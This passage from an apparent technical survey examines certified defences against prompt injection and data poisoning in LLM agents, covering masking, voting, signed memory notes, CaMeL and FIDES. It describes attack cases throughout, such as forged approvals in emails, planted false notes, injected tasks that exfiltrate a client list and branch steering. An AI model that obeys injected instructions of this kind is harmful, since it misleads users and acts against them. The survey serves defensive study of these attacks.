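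Random choices don't help either, as Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, showed for classifiers in general. Write $q_i$ for the probability that the defence answers $x_i$ correctly under the worst attack. For any group of inputs that have different right answers and share a corrupted version,

$$\sum_i q_i \le 1.$$

A hundred million invoices can be identical except for an eight-digit account number, and an attacker can turn any of them into any other. On average over those invoices, no defence can recover the original account number more reliably than a blind guess.

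Dai and colleagues use such inequalities to calculate the best accuracy any classifier could reach on a dataset under attack. With three equally likely inputs, the best accuracy is one half if the attacker can make any two of them identical, and one third if he can make all three identical. As the attacker's budget grows, he can make more inputs identical. In a simulation with three classes, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) shows that the lowest achievable loss rises to that of a random guess.

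If one of the three inputs occurs at least half the time, the best defence is to always give that input's answer, whatever input is received. For invoices, this would mean always paying the account already on file, which is safe until the supplier changes banks.

### Why images often escape

An attacker who can overwrite one patch in each of two pictures can make them identical only if they already match everywhere outside those two patches. Photographs of different things seldom match that closely. When they do, two masks can hide every difference between them, so PatchCleanser's test with pairs of masks must fail on at least one.

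The same reasoning applies to an account number that an email states twice. If an attacker changes one mention, the reader can't tell which number is genuine, because a single edit to an original with either number could have produced the same email. If the email states the number three times and a single edit can change only one mention, the number that appears twice is the genuine one. Repetition doesn't help if the attacker controls the whole email.

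*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to fill in missing parts of photographs. Hiding 75% of each picture worked well, whereas BERT, an earlier language model trained in a similar way, typically had 15% of its text hidden. The paper attributes the difference to redundancy: neighbouring parts of an image often reveal what is missing, while each word in a text carries more meaning. The model's reconstructions are often plausible without being correct, which may be enough for recognising an animal but is useless for recovering an account number.

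Images are also harder to certify when the evidence is small or concentrated. Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser generally certified more pictures of large objects than of small ones, which a patch may cover completely. It certified every test picture of a hamster but only 4% of those showing an Appenzeller, a breed of dog. Against patches of similar relative size, it certified 96.3% of flower photographs but 18.4% of photographed house digits. Training on partly blanked pictures raised those figures to 98.0% and 71.7%.

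The patch's position matters as much for object detectors, which find and label each object in a scene. In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) exclude patches that hide a whole object, since a person couldn't detect it either. Against a patch covering 1% of the picture, their defence guaranteed detection of 58.9% of objects on one benchmark when the patch was far from the object, but only 18.0% when the patch was over it.

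Much of an agent's work resembles the case of the hidden object, because the information it needs appears in only one place. A calendar entry gives a meeting's time once, an invoice has one account number, and a configuration file usually has one line for each setting. Neither voting nor masking could protect the five-token fact in the earlier example for the same reason.

### Counting documents and counting witnesses

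A sticker has to fit on the road sign, and a large one attracts attention. No comparable limit applies to how many web pages an attacker can publish, and enough of them can break RobustRAG's condition that hostile passages be a minority. ObjectSeeker can run without knowing the patch's size, but its paper notes that any certificate still has to specify what the attacker can do.

Even when the attacker controls only one source, other sites may copy it. Suppose that ten retrieved pages give a museum's reopening date and seven of them repeat one press release. If the release is false, the vote is seven to three for the wrong date. A filter that looks for the largest group of agreeing documents, as ReliabilityRAG does, would choose the seven copies. The attacker corrupted only one source, but a certificate that counts documents would need to allow for seven corrupted documents.

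If each origin counted once, the true date would win by three votes to one. But the software would have to identify which pages share an origin. Comparing their wording catches exact copies but misses good paraphrases, and it can't show that twenty apparently unrelated sites belong to one person.

### An experiment with altered passages

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, September 2026) measured what happens as an attacker corrupts more of the retrieved evidence. Fasolino gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B three passages per question and told it to answer only from those passages or reply "Not enough information". The 37 distinct questions concerned well-known facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Most passages came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, but many of its sentences were too short to support a full answer, so Fasolino added ten passages of his own.

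The simulated attacker edited passages after the search chose them, by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a "not". Some passages contained nothing suitable to change, so the analysis counts the edits actually made. Of the questions the model answered correctly from clean passages, the *fooled rate* is the share it no longer answered correctly after the edits.

| Passages altered | Runs | Fooled rate | Answer repeats altered text | Model declines to answer |
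|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The 72.0% counts refusals as well as false answers, so it isn't the rate at which the model asserted falsehoods. Some answers quoted the altered text and then called the evidence insufficient. The increase from row to row is also hard to interpret exactly, because the rows contain different mixes of questions. For example, the model declined to answer in 31.3% of the runs where no edit was possible, compared with 12.2% when it was given all the questions with clean passages. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%.

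Still, altering one of the three passages eliminated more than a third of the model's correct answers. A likely reason is that often only one passage contained the full answer. The instruction to rely on the passages also kept the model from using what it had learned in training. When allowed to answer from memory without passages, it got 83.7% right, compared with 77.6% from clean passages. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer every time. A less strict instruction might help with questions about the Eiffel Tower, but a model can't have learned the contents of an invoice written after its training.

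These figures replace those in an earlier version of the study, in which a programming error had put one altered passage into the supposedly clean condition. Fasolino also withdrew a ranking of the three kinds of edit because the three had not all altered the same number of passages.

### When the data should contain instructions

Suppose a user asks an agent to complete the five tasks on a to-do list, and an attacker adds a sixth that tells the agent to send the client list to an outside address. The result is identical to a genuine list of six tasks, so a certificate against one added line would require the agent to carry out only the original five, even when the user wrote all six. Masking can't identify the attack either, because hiding any line removes one task, whether the line is genuine or hostile. MELON's false alarms came from similar requests, in which users had asked the agent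 to follow instructions in a file.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that such cases will become common as agents do more by themselves. Agents already load *skill files*, written instructions for a kind of task, and act on emailed approvals. In one of the paper's examples, an email requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The danger is that the approval may be false, not that the email hides a command. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore true ones.

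Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their analysis on *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the conditions that permit it. They apply the same test to actions. An attacker can supply a false value for any of these factors, such as a forged approval, that would make the action appropriate if it were true. He can also try to sway the agent's judgement without falsifying any of the factors, for instance by writing that the user will lose a client unless the agent replies at once.

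Their theorem applies the argument about two inputs to actions. The approval is real in one case and forged by an attacker in the other, but after all available checks, the agent has the same information in both. If it acts with probability $p$, it carries out the attack with probability $p$ and blocks the legitimate request with probability $1-p$. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

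The theorem does not prove that such a pair of states exists in every deployment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a trusted check, such as a cryptographic signature or a question to the user, can remove the ambiguity. They are pessimistic because each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones. That is plausible for an agent with broad duties, but an agent that can do only a few things may need only a few checks.

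Their experiments show how vulnerable current agents are without such checks. In one, a language model rewrote emails until an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply that its user had not authorised. This worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message in which the user gave permission. The same emails also worked on three other models, 63.3% to 92.6% of the time.

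All of these attacks were avoidable. A mail program keeps a record of what its user has sent, so software could check a quoted message against that record. A rule that only the user's direct request can authorise a reply would have stopped every one of the attacks, but it would also rule out genuine permission given by email.

Clearer instructions also helped. In another test, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with a request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

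Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different argument, about software that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. If similar prompts get similar rewrites and safe prompts pass unchanged, then some prompt on the boundary of the unsafe region must also pass unchanged, so the software can't make every output safe. The result does not cover systems that may reject a prompt, such as an agent that stops and asks its user.

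### Signing what an agent remembers

*Provenance*, a verifiable record of who wrote a piece of data, gives the defender information that the attacker can't forge. If a supplier signs its invoices with a secret key, an attacker who changes the account number can't produce a valid signature. The altered invoice then differs from every genuine one, so the system can flag it without also flagging genuine invoices. The system still can't recover the right number, because the attacker can overwrite the only copy. With a single source, signatures therefore allow certified detection but not certified recovery. Information-flow labels, which restrict what an agent may do with data, also depend on knowing where the data came from.

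*SMSR* (Sharma, June 2026) applied provenance to agents that save notes and retrieve them in later sessions. An attacker may plant a false note, such as a wrong spending limit, that misleads other users. SMSR's server uses a secret key to compute a tag from each note's text, session and time, and the agent reads only notes with valid tags. An attacker who writes directly to the database without the key has at most a $2^{-256}$ chance of producing a valid tag. In tests with 15 questions about company policy, tagging cut the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero.

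Sharma also presents a theorem that no filter can certify safety by examining only the content of notes. In the proof, the attacker writes a fluent, relevant note that contains a false claim. As stated, the theorem is too strong, because a filter that rejects every note is safe. The argument about identical inputs gives a sound version. If a filter accepts a genuine note that raises the spending limit to $50,000, it must also accept the same words from an attacker.

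A tag proves only that a note came through the normal channel. A legitimate user can tell the agent something false, and the server will sign the resulting note. With tags alone, such attacks still succeeded at least 93% of the time. SMSR therefore adds random ablation. It retrieves $m$ signed notes, draws $k$ of them at random, answers from those, and repeats this $n$ times. The probability $p$ that one draw avoids all $t$ hostile notes follows the earlier formula for randomly kept tokens, with $m$ and $t$ replacing that formula's $n$ and $r$.

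Treating every draw with a hostile note as lost, the probability that the attacker controls a majority of the draws is

$$\delta = \sum_{i=\lceil n/2 \rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{i} (1-p)^i\, p^{\,n-i}.$$

With 20 notes, one of them hostile, and five draws of five notes each, $p$ is 75% and $\delta$ is 10.4%. The measured attack success rate was 8.0% over 450 trials. In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which wrote the false note itself. SMSR cut the attack success rate in that test from 65.3% to 5.3%. SMSR used about ten model calls per question instead of one.

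The bound needs a stricter voting rule than the one in the paper. The proof assumes a malicious answer needs more than half the votes to win, but SMSR returns the most common of three verdicts (correct, malicious or neither). With seven draws, the malicious verdict would win with three votes if the other two got two each. Returning an answer only when more than half the draws agree would satisfy the proof's assumption.

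The verdicts are a harder problem because they come from a language model acting as judge, and each test question had a known right answer and a known false one. In real use, a judge that could already tell the true spending limit from a false one would make the agent's notes unnecessary. The software could instead group answers by meaning. Voting on exact wording works poorly because runs with the hostile note all repeat one claim, while the others say "I don't know" in different ways. In one set of 15 trials, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the vote used exact wording and 13.3% when it used verdicts.

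The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of hostile notes grows. With 20 notes, $\delta$ rises to 40.2% for two hostile notes and 68.4% for three. Keeping $\delta$ below 10% requires 21 retrieved notes for one hostile note, 39 for two and 57 for three. Sharma suggests limiting how many notes each user can add and rejecting near-duplicates. Since the tags already include the session, the software could count all notes from one session as a single source, although an attacker could still open several sessions.

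Random ablation can't distinguish a lone false note from a lone true one. If only one of the 20 notes states the real spending limit, that note also has only a 10.4% chance of appearing in most of the draws. Otherwise, most runs have to answer without it. The bound limits how often a planted answer wins, but it doesn't guarantee that the right answer wins. On clean questions, SMSR's accuracy was 85%, compared with 90% without the defence, so most of those questions probably didn't depend on a single note.

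## Does a guarantee survive a long sequence of actions?

An agent may take 20 or more steps to finish a task, and each action affects what it reads next. The certificates described so far each cover only one answer or action. CertVLA, for instance, certifies each robot movement but has to assume that a run of nearly clean movements completes the task.

### What an agent's certificate should promise

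Suppose that an agent makes the tool calls $a_1, \dots, a_T$ when nobody attacks it, and $a'_1, a'_2, \dots$ under attack. For every attack within the budget, a certificate could promise:

- the same trajectory, so that $a'_t = a_t$ at every step;
- a completed task, so that the final state meets the user's goal;
- no forbidden action, so that no $a'_t$ belongs to a set $H$ of harmful calls.

Keeping the same trajectory is stricter than most users need. If an agent has to read two files, the order rarely matters.

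An agent can complete its task and still do harm along the way, so a completed task does not show that the agent acted safely. *SINGED* (2026) tests an agent that searches for a program, installs it and runs it. Every candidate program returns the same correct result, but a counterfeit one also does harm while it runs. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated robot teams, where a compromised robot sometimes passed the harmful action to a teammate and still completed its own task.

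An agent that does nothing never takes a forbidden action, so a guarantee against forbidden actions is useful only alongside a measured rate of completed tasks. The set $H$ also depends on the request, since a payment is harmful only if the user didn't ask for it. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) handles this by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and never obeys injected instructions. In a typical insecure agent, the surrounding software allows an injected call that the reference agent could not make.

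### Counting the poisoned examples behind a tool call

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines two guarantees for generated text that match two of these promises. *Stability* means the attacker can't change any token of the output. *Validity* means the attacker can't make the model produce any output from a chosen set of harmful ones. If the attacker makes a cleaning tip begin "To sanitize" instead of "You should", stability has failed, but validity fails only if the tip recommends something harmful, such as mixing bleach with ammonia.

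*Targeted Partition Aggregation* (TPA) defends against an attacker who alters the model's training data but not the prompt. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote on the output. A poisoned example can corrupt only the model trained on its part, and the proof assumes that the attacker then controls that model's vote.

Suppose 20 models vote on the next tool call. Ten vote to search files, six to read email, four to create an event and none to send money. Changing three votes from searching to reading is enough to alter the result, but forcing a payment takes more. The attack that changes the fewest votes takes them from the leader until it is level with the runner-up, and then from both. Moving five votes from searching and one from reading gives sending money six votes, against five, five and four for the other options,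 so the attacker needs at least six poisoned examples. TPA is meant to calculate this number for any output the defender wants to rule out.

To test tool calls, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples, covering 150 tools, among 500 copies of a small model and had the copies vote on each call. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. They report that forcing a different valid call would take at least 249 poisoned examples in the median case, or 0.5% of the training data. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one copy, so 20 tool calls would take 50 minutes.

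The 249 may be too high, because the published formula has an error. It counts all the votes the harmful call needs to win, including those it already has. If 500 models split 300 to 200, changing 50 votes produces a tie, but the formula gives 250. In any contest between two calls, it gives half the number of models, however close the vote is. The formula is right only when the harmful call starts with no votes. The paper's method for several turns does subtract the starting votes.

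That method counts an attack as successful only if the attacker wins every turn. For example, if a user asks "Are you sure?" after a harmful reply, the poisoned model must repeat the harmful advice for the attack to count. The attacker must pick one set of poisoned examples for the whole conversation, and an optimisation program finds the most turns that any one set could change. This criterion is too lenient on the defence when the model is an agent, because a single forced payment may be all the attacker wants. The defender would need to prove that the attacker can't change even one turn.

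TPA also gives no protection against text that the models read while working, because an injected email reaches every model, while a poisoned training example reaches only one in 500. Ghitu and Wicker leave prompt-based attacks as an open problem. Their definitions still apply to prompt injection, and a corrected count would also apply if the votes came from masked or isolated copies of the input and the attacker could affect only a few of those copies.

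### Certifying every step

A guarantee on the whole trajectory requires a certificate at every step. If 95% of steps have one and the steps are independent, the share of 20-step runs with a certificate throughout is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

If steps were independent, the defender would have to certify 99.7% of them to certify 95% of 20-step runs. Real steps aren't independent, so the result also depends on how the uncertified steps are distributed. Suppose 95% of steps are certified. If the uncertified steps all fall in the same few runs, up to 95% of runs could be fully certified, but if they are spread as widely as possible, none might be.

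Each certificate that relies on random sampling also has some chance of being wrong. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) measured how this affects software that approves or refuses an agent's proposed actions. When each certificate had a 0.1% chance of error, the software could approve 12% of the safe decisions in a simulated finance task. But over 1,000 decisions those chances add up to 100%, which leaves no guarantee for the sequence. Keeping the total at 1% reduced the approval rate for safe decisions to 3.5% over 1,000 decisions and 0.5% over a million. A version without sampling approved 64% of safe decisions, regardless of the sequence's length.

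Voting can prevent random errors from accumulating. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. For each move, their system sampled answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong samples agree, the right move wins with probability

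$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

With $p = 95\%$ and $k = 3$, the right move wins 99.985% of the time at each step and has a 99.7% chance of winning at all 20 steps. However, the samples all come from the same prompt, so an injected instruction affects them all. If it lowers $p$ to 40%, the right move wins only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further.

Research on game-playing agents offers a way to avoid certifying each step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total score of a game and allow individual actions to change. In Pong, for example, a wrong move matters little while the ball is far from the paddle. Their agent adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation. The attacker may adapt to everything that has happened so far, but the total size of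 his changes over the whole game, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is at most $B$. If the agent reaches a given score with probability $p$ without an attack, it does so under attack with probability at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $p = 99\%$ and $B = \sigma$, the guarantee is about 91%. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, because the attacker has to spread one budget over all of them.

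This doesn't carry over easily to injected text, which isn't small in any comparable sense. A guaranteed score is also less useful when one action can do most of the damage. An office agent that handles 99 emails correctly but forwards the client list on the hundredth would still score well.

### After one uncertified step

In the masking proof, the copy that hides the attacker's text is identical to the clean input with the same part masked. In a longer task, the clean input at step 5 is what the agent would have read at that step without an attack. If the first four calls match the clean run and the environment responds the same way, the agent reads the clean history plus the attacker's text, and the proof applies again.

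Suppose step 3 has no certificate and the agent opens the attacker's web page instead of the user's calendar. The clean input for step 4 contains the calendar, which the agent never read. Masking the attacker's page can't restore the calendar, so a certificate that compares each step with the clean run gives no guarantee from step 4 on. Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem in earlier work on games, where a failure at one step made the certificate for the total score vacuous or impractical to compute.

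Hostile text also accumulates, even when every step goes well. If each of ten tool results contains one injected span, the agent reads ten spans at step 11. Double masking would then require the right call under every combination of 20 masks, and that many masks would usually hide most of the context. The software could drop old results after each step, but the agent may need them later. Summarising them doesn't solve the problem, because the summary may repeat the attacker's claims in new words that no mask is sure to cover.

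A certificate that checks the actual state at each step doesn't need a clean run for comparison. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), the defender states in a formal language what must be true before and after each kind of action. A small program checks the first condition, executes the action and checks the second, and the state after one action must be the starting state of the next. The chain of checks fails at the first unsafe step. This can rule out forbidden actions if the conditions describe them correctly, but it doesn't show that the agent is still doing what the user wanted.

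### Comparing tool calls

Voting and masking both depend on copies of the model giving outputs that software can match. If a user asks an agent to find Anna's address and book a meeting room, half the copies might look up the address first and half might check the room first. Both orders are correct, but neither call has a majority. The arguments of a call vary even more, since two copies may write the same email in different words. Ghitu and Wicker point out that votes also split when models vote on long phrases instead of single tokens.

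*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a vote among agents can be guaranteed to match the most common verdict among the honest ones. Ten agents, at most two of them hostile, gave verdicts on claims. The guarantee holds if the winning verdict leads by more than two votes. On 50 tasks, the lead was that large 72% of the time when the hostile agents wrote independently and 64% when they read the others' answers first. Even a guaranteed verdict may be false, since most of the honest agents may be wrong.

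A weakness in their original system shows why the size of the lead matters. On one claim, the honest agents voted five to three for "insufficient evidence" over "support". Both hostile agents voted "support", which tied the count, and the published tie-breaking rule favoured "support". The system then issued a valid certificate for a verdict that most honest agents had rejected.

Comparing the agents' written reasons worked badly. Xu and colleagues measured the angle between each explanation's embedding and the centre of the group. Their filter accepted only explanations within 37 degrees, but one honest explanation in ten was at least 57 degrees away. About 90% of the attacks designed to evade the filter fell within the limit. A stricter output format reduced the spread of the honest answers by a factor of about twenty and made the attacks easier to separate, but this was a pilot with only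 eight tasks.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores the others' answers, discards some of the lowest-scoring ones and revises its own. With one adversarial agent and two weak ones among seven, a majority vote of the non-adversarial agents solved 78% to 79% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 38% to 49% for an earlier method that trusted each agent's report of its own confidence. The theory guarantees that a reliable agent keeps only answers that it scores at least as high as the lowest-scored answer from a reliable agent, but a persuasive wrong answer can meet that standard. The method is also meant for questions with one checkable answer, and tasks such as writing an email or a shell command usually don't have one.

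All such votes depend on a limit on the number of hostile agents, but one injected message can spread between agents. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, giving each robot its own model call reduced the spread of harmful actions, but a crafted prompt still passed through the robots' shared memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that classical voting theory assumes a fixed number of faulty participants, while the number of compromised agents can grow during operation.

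### Side effects and cost

Masking a single step doesn't have to repeat any action, because the software can collect a proposed tool call from the model under every mask and execute only the winner. MELON similarly collects tool calls from its masked run without executing them. This still takes many model calls. Ten masks form 100 ordered pairs, so a simple implementation of double masking can make 100 model calls at a step and 2,000 over 20 steps. Reusing the result when the same two masks appear in the other order reduces these totals to 55 and 1,100. If all ten one-mask copies agree at every step, the defence stops after the first round and makes only 200 model calls over the 20 steps.

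Repeating the whole task is more dangerous. A defender might run the agent once for each retrieved document and vote on the outcomes, as RobustRAG does with answers. If the task includes paying an invoice, ten runs could make ten payments before the vote. A *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the environment, solves this for files, but a defender can't copy a bank or another person's inbox. Even reading can have side effects, because a request for a web page can send private data to the site's owner.

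*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) avoids these effects by giving the extra runs read-only access. When an agent proposes a change to cloud infrastructure, trusted software collects the relevant data and passes it to several models in sandboxes without a network connection. The models vote, and a separate program makes the change if enough of them approve. In tests, the share of unsafe changes approved fell from 18.5% with one model to 0.3%, and the vote added a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. The vote doesn't provide a worst-case guarantee, because the models read the same proposal and evidence, and one injected passage could mislead several of them. He and Yu acknowledge that models often fail together.

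### Settling for a narrower guarantee

Certifying only high-stakes actions, such as payments and deletions, avoids most of the overhead. CAGE certifies such actions when the decision depends on a structured record, such as a risk score and its source. It assumes that the source label may be wrong and the score slightly off, and approves an action only if it would be safe under every combination of the two errors.

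Errors need to be checked together, because two errors that are harmless separately can combine to break a limit. In an example from Delattre and colleagues, a payment has a risk score of 0.46, which may be off by 0.10. The score is labeled as coming from a credit check, which has a limit of 0.60, but the label may be wrong, and the limit for a sanctions check is 0.52. If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is below 0.60. If only the label is wrong, the score of 0.46 is still below 0.52. But if both are wrong, the score could be 0.56, which exceeds 0.52, so CAGE refuses the payment and sends it to a person.

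On data from real card transactions, the version with exact policy checks approved 57% of decisions and left 43% for human review. Its guarantee applies to one decision at a time and does not cover resistance to prompt injection. Certifying only the payment leaves the earlier steps open to attack. If hostile text causes the agent to save a false account number at step 3, a certified payment at step 15 may use that number.

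Votes are easier to compare when the copies choose from a small menu of actions, but the vote may guarantee only that the agent chooses "pay the invoice", not which account it pays. Adding each approved account to the menu would cover that choice, but only for suppliers the user already knows.

Another remedy is to separate reading from acting. A model without tools reads the outside text and returns a value of a fixed type, such as a date. The acting model never reads the text. Injected commands then can't reach the tools directly, and votes over dates are easy to count. The date can still be false, though, and the agent loses any information that doesn't fit the type, such as a note that the meeting has moved online. Fixed permission rules can limit what a false value affects.

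Certified detection is better suited to long tasks than to single answers. Suppose the agent executes a tool call only if the model proposes the same call under every mask, and otherwise stops. If one mask hides all the hostile text read so far, and the model would make the right call under each mask on the clean input, then every executed call matches the clean run, and the agent never continues from a corrupted history. With ten masks, a 20-step task takes 200 model queries.

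False alarms accumulate as missing certificates do. If each clean step has an independent 1% chance of raising one, 18% of clean 20-step runs stop early. An attacker can also cause alarms on purpose. When Delattre and colleagues simulated an attacker who steered records towards the edge of what the policy allows, the share of decisions that CAGE refused to approve rose from 41% to 99%. CAGE never approved an unsafe action within its budget, but it became almost unusable. Limiting the number of requests from each source brought the share of refusals down to 37%, but an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

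Stopping can also do harm by itself. If an alarm stops the agent after it cancels a user's old hotel booking but before it makes the new one, the user has nowhere to stay, even though every call the agent made was correct.

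## What can be proved by restricting what an agent may do?

Voting and masking certify a model's output. A defender can instead prove that outside text cannot make the agent take certain actions. This proof is about the software around the model, so it doesn't depend on how well the model resists hostile text.

### A plan written before the agent reads anything

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Simon Willison's *dual LLM* pattern, in which one model plans and another reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe its steps in *CaMeLoT*:

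1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each result in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined* model that has no tools. This model returns a value of a requested type, such as an email address.
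4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, the arguments and their labels. The interpreter makes the call only if the policy allows it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in the team's chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3 p.m. The program has three lines, which read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the email. An attacker has posted a message in the channel telling the agent to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. Even if the message influences the quarantined model, that model can only return an email address, and no line of the program forwards an inbox.

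The attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. A policy that requires recipients' addresses to come from a trusted source blocks the email, because anyone can post in the channel that the address came from. It also blocks the email when the address is right, since that address comes from the same channel. The user then has to confirm the address.

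If the user instead supplies Bob's address and asks the agent to send him a summary of the channel, the policy allows the email. The attacker can't redirect the email but can falsify the summary.

### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the protected property *control-flow integrity*. Let $\pi$ be the program written from the user's request, and let $d$ be everything that the tools return, including hostile text. The agent's tool calls then satisfy

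$$\text{calls}(\pi, d) \in \text{Paths}(\pi) \quad \text{for every } d,$$

where $\text{Paths}(\pi)$ contains every sequence of calls that the program permits. The policy check also ensures that every executed call satisfies the policy. Since $d$ can be anything, there is no corruption budget, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker wrote every document the agent reads.

The attacker may still influence which permitted path the agent takes. If the program creates a calendar event whenever an email contains a meeting request, a hostile email can make it create a false one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering* and don't count it as a violation. The guarantee therefore rules out forbidden actions but doesn't ensure that the agent completes the task or makes the same calls it would make without an attack.

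The attacker can also falsify any tool-call argument that the policy doesn't restrict. *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper from NVIDIA (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), gives an example in which a user asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet and the agent looks up the price online. CaMeL's payment policy for AgentDojo restricts the source of the recipient's name but not the source of the amount, so a hostile page can inflate the payment. The same policy blocks a legitimate request to pay an emailed bill, because the recipient's details come from the email.

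*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

The drop in completed tasks was larger when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to choose the steps before seeing any data.

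CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to a team of agents. One agent may include text from a tool result in its request to another, which then treats that text as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the fix.

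CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole task, such as that every incident ticket must eventually be closed. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program against such rules before any tool runs, so a plan that would break a rule at its last step is rejected at the start instead of leaving the task half finished. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject a safe program.

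### Labels in an ordinary agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model choose one tool call at a time. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both.

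FIDES can enforce two main policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if the decision is based on trusted data, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. Under the first policy, an ordinary agent that has read one untrusted email could not take any consequential action for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted tool results with variable names, which the planner can pass to tools without seeing the contents.

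Sometimes the planner needs to know what a variable contains. If a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and create the event, it can have an isolated model answer yes or no to whether there is a request. A policy may let the planner act on that answer because it carries only one bit of untrusted information. The isolated model then extracts the details, which go to the calendar tool without the planner seeing them. As with CaMeL, a hostile email can cause a false event, but there is little room for it to pass the planner instructions to do anything else.

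For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*. Let $g$ be the combined effect on stored data of the steps the agent took. If two sets of stored data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, agree on everything public, then $g(d_1)$ and $g(d_2)$ also agree on everything public. The agent's steps therefore can't copy a secret into a public place. An observer might still infer something about a secret from which steps the agent chose. Preventing that would mean banning almost every public action after the agent reads a secret, so Costa and colleagues exclude such inferences from the guarantee.

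They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With policies, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent, but far fewer than an agent without policies. A stronger model, o1, raised its score on travel tasks to 68%. FIDES failed many of the banking tasks by design, because they involved following instructions in a file.

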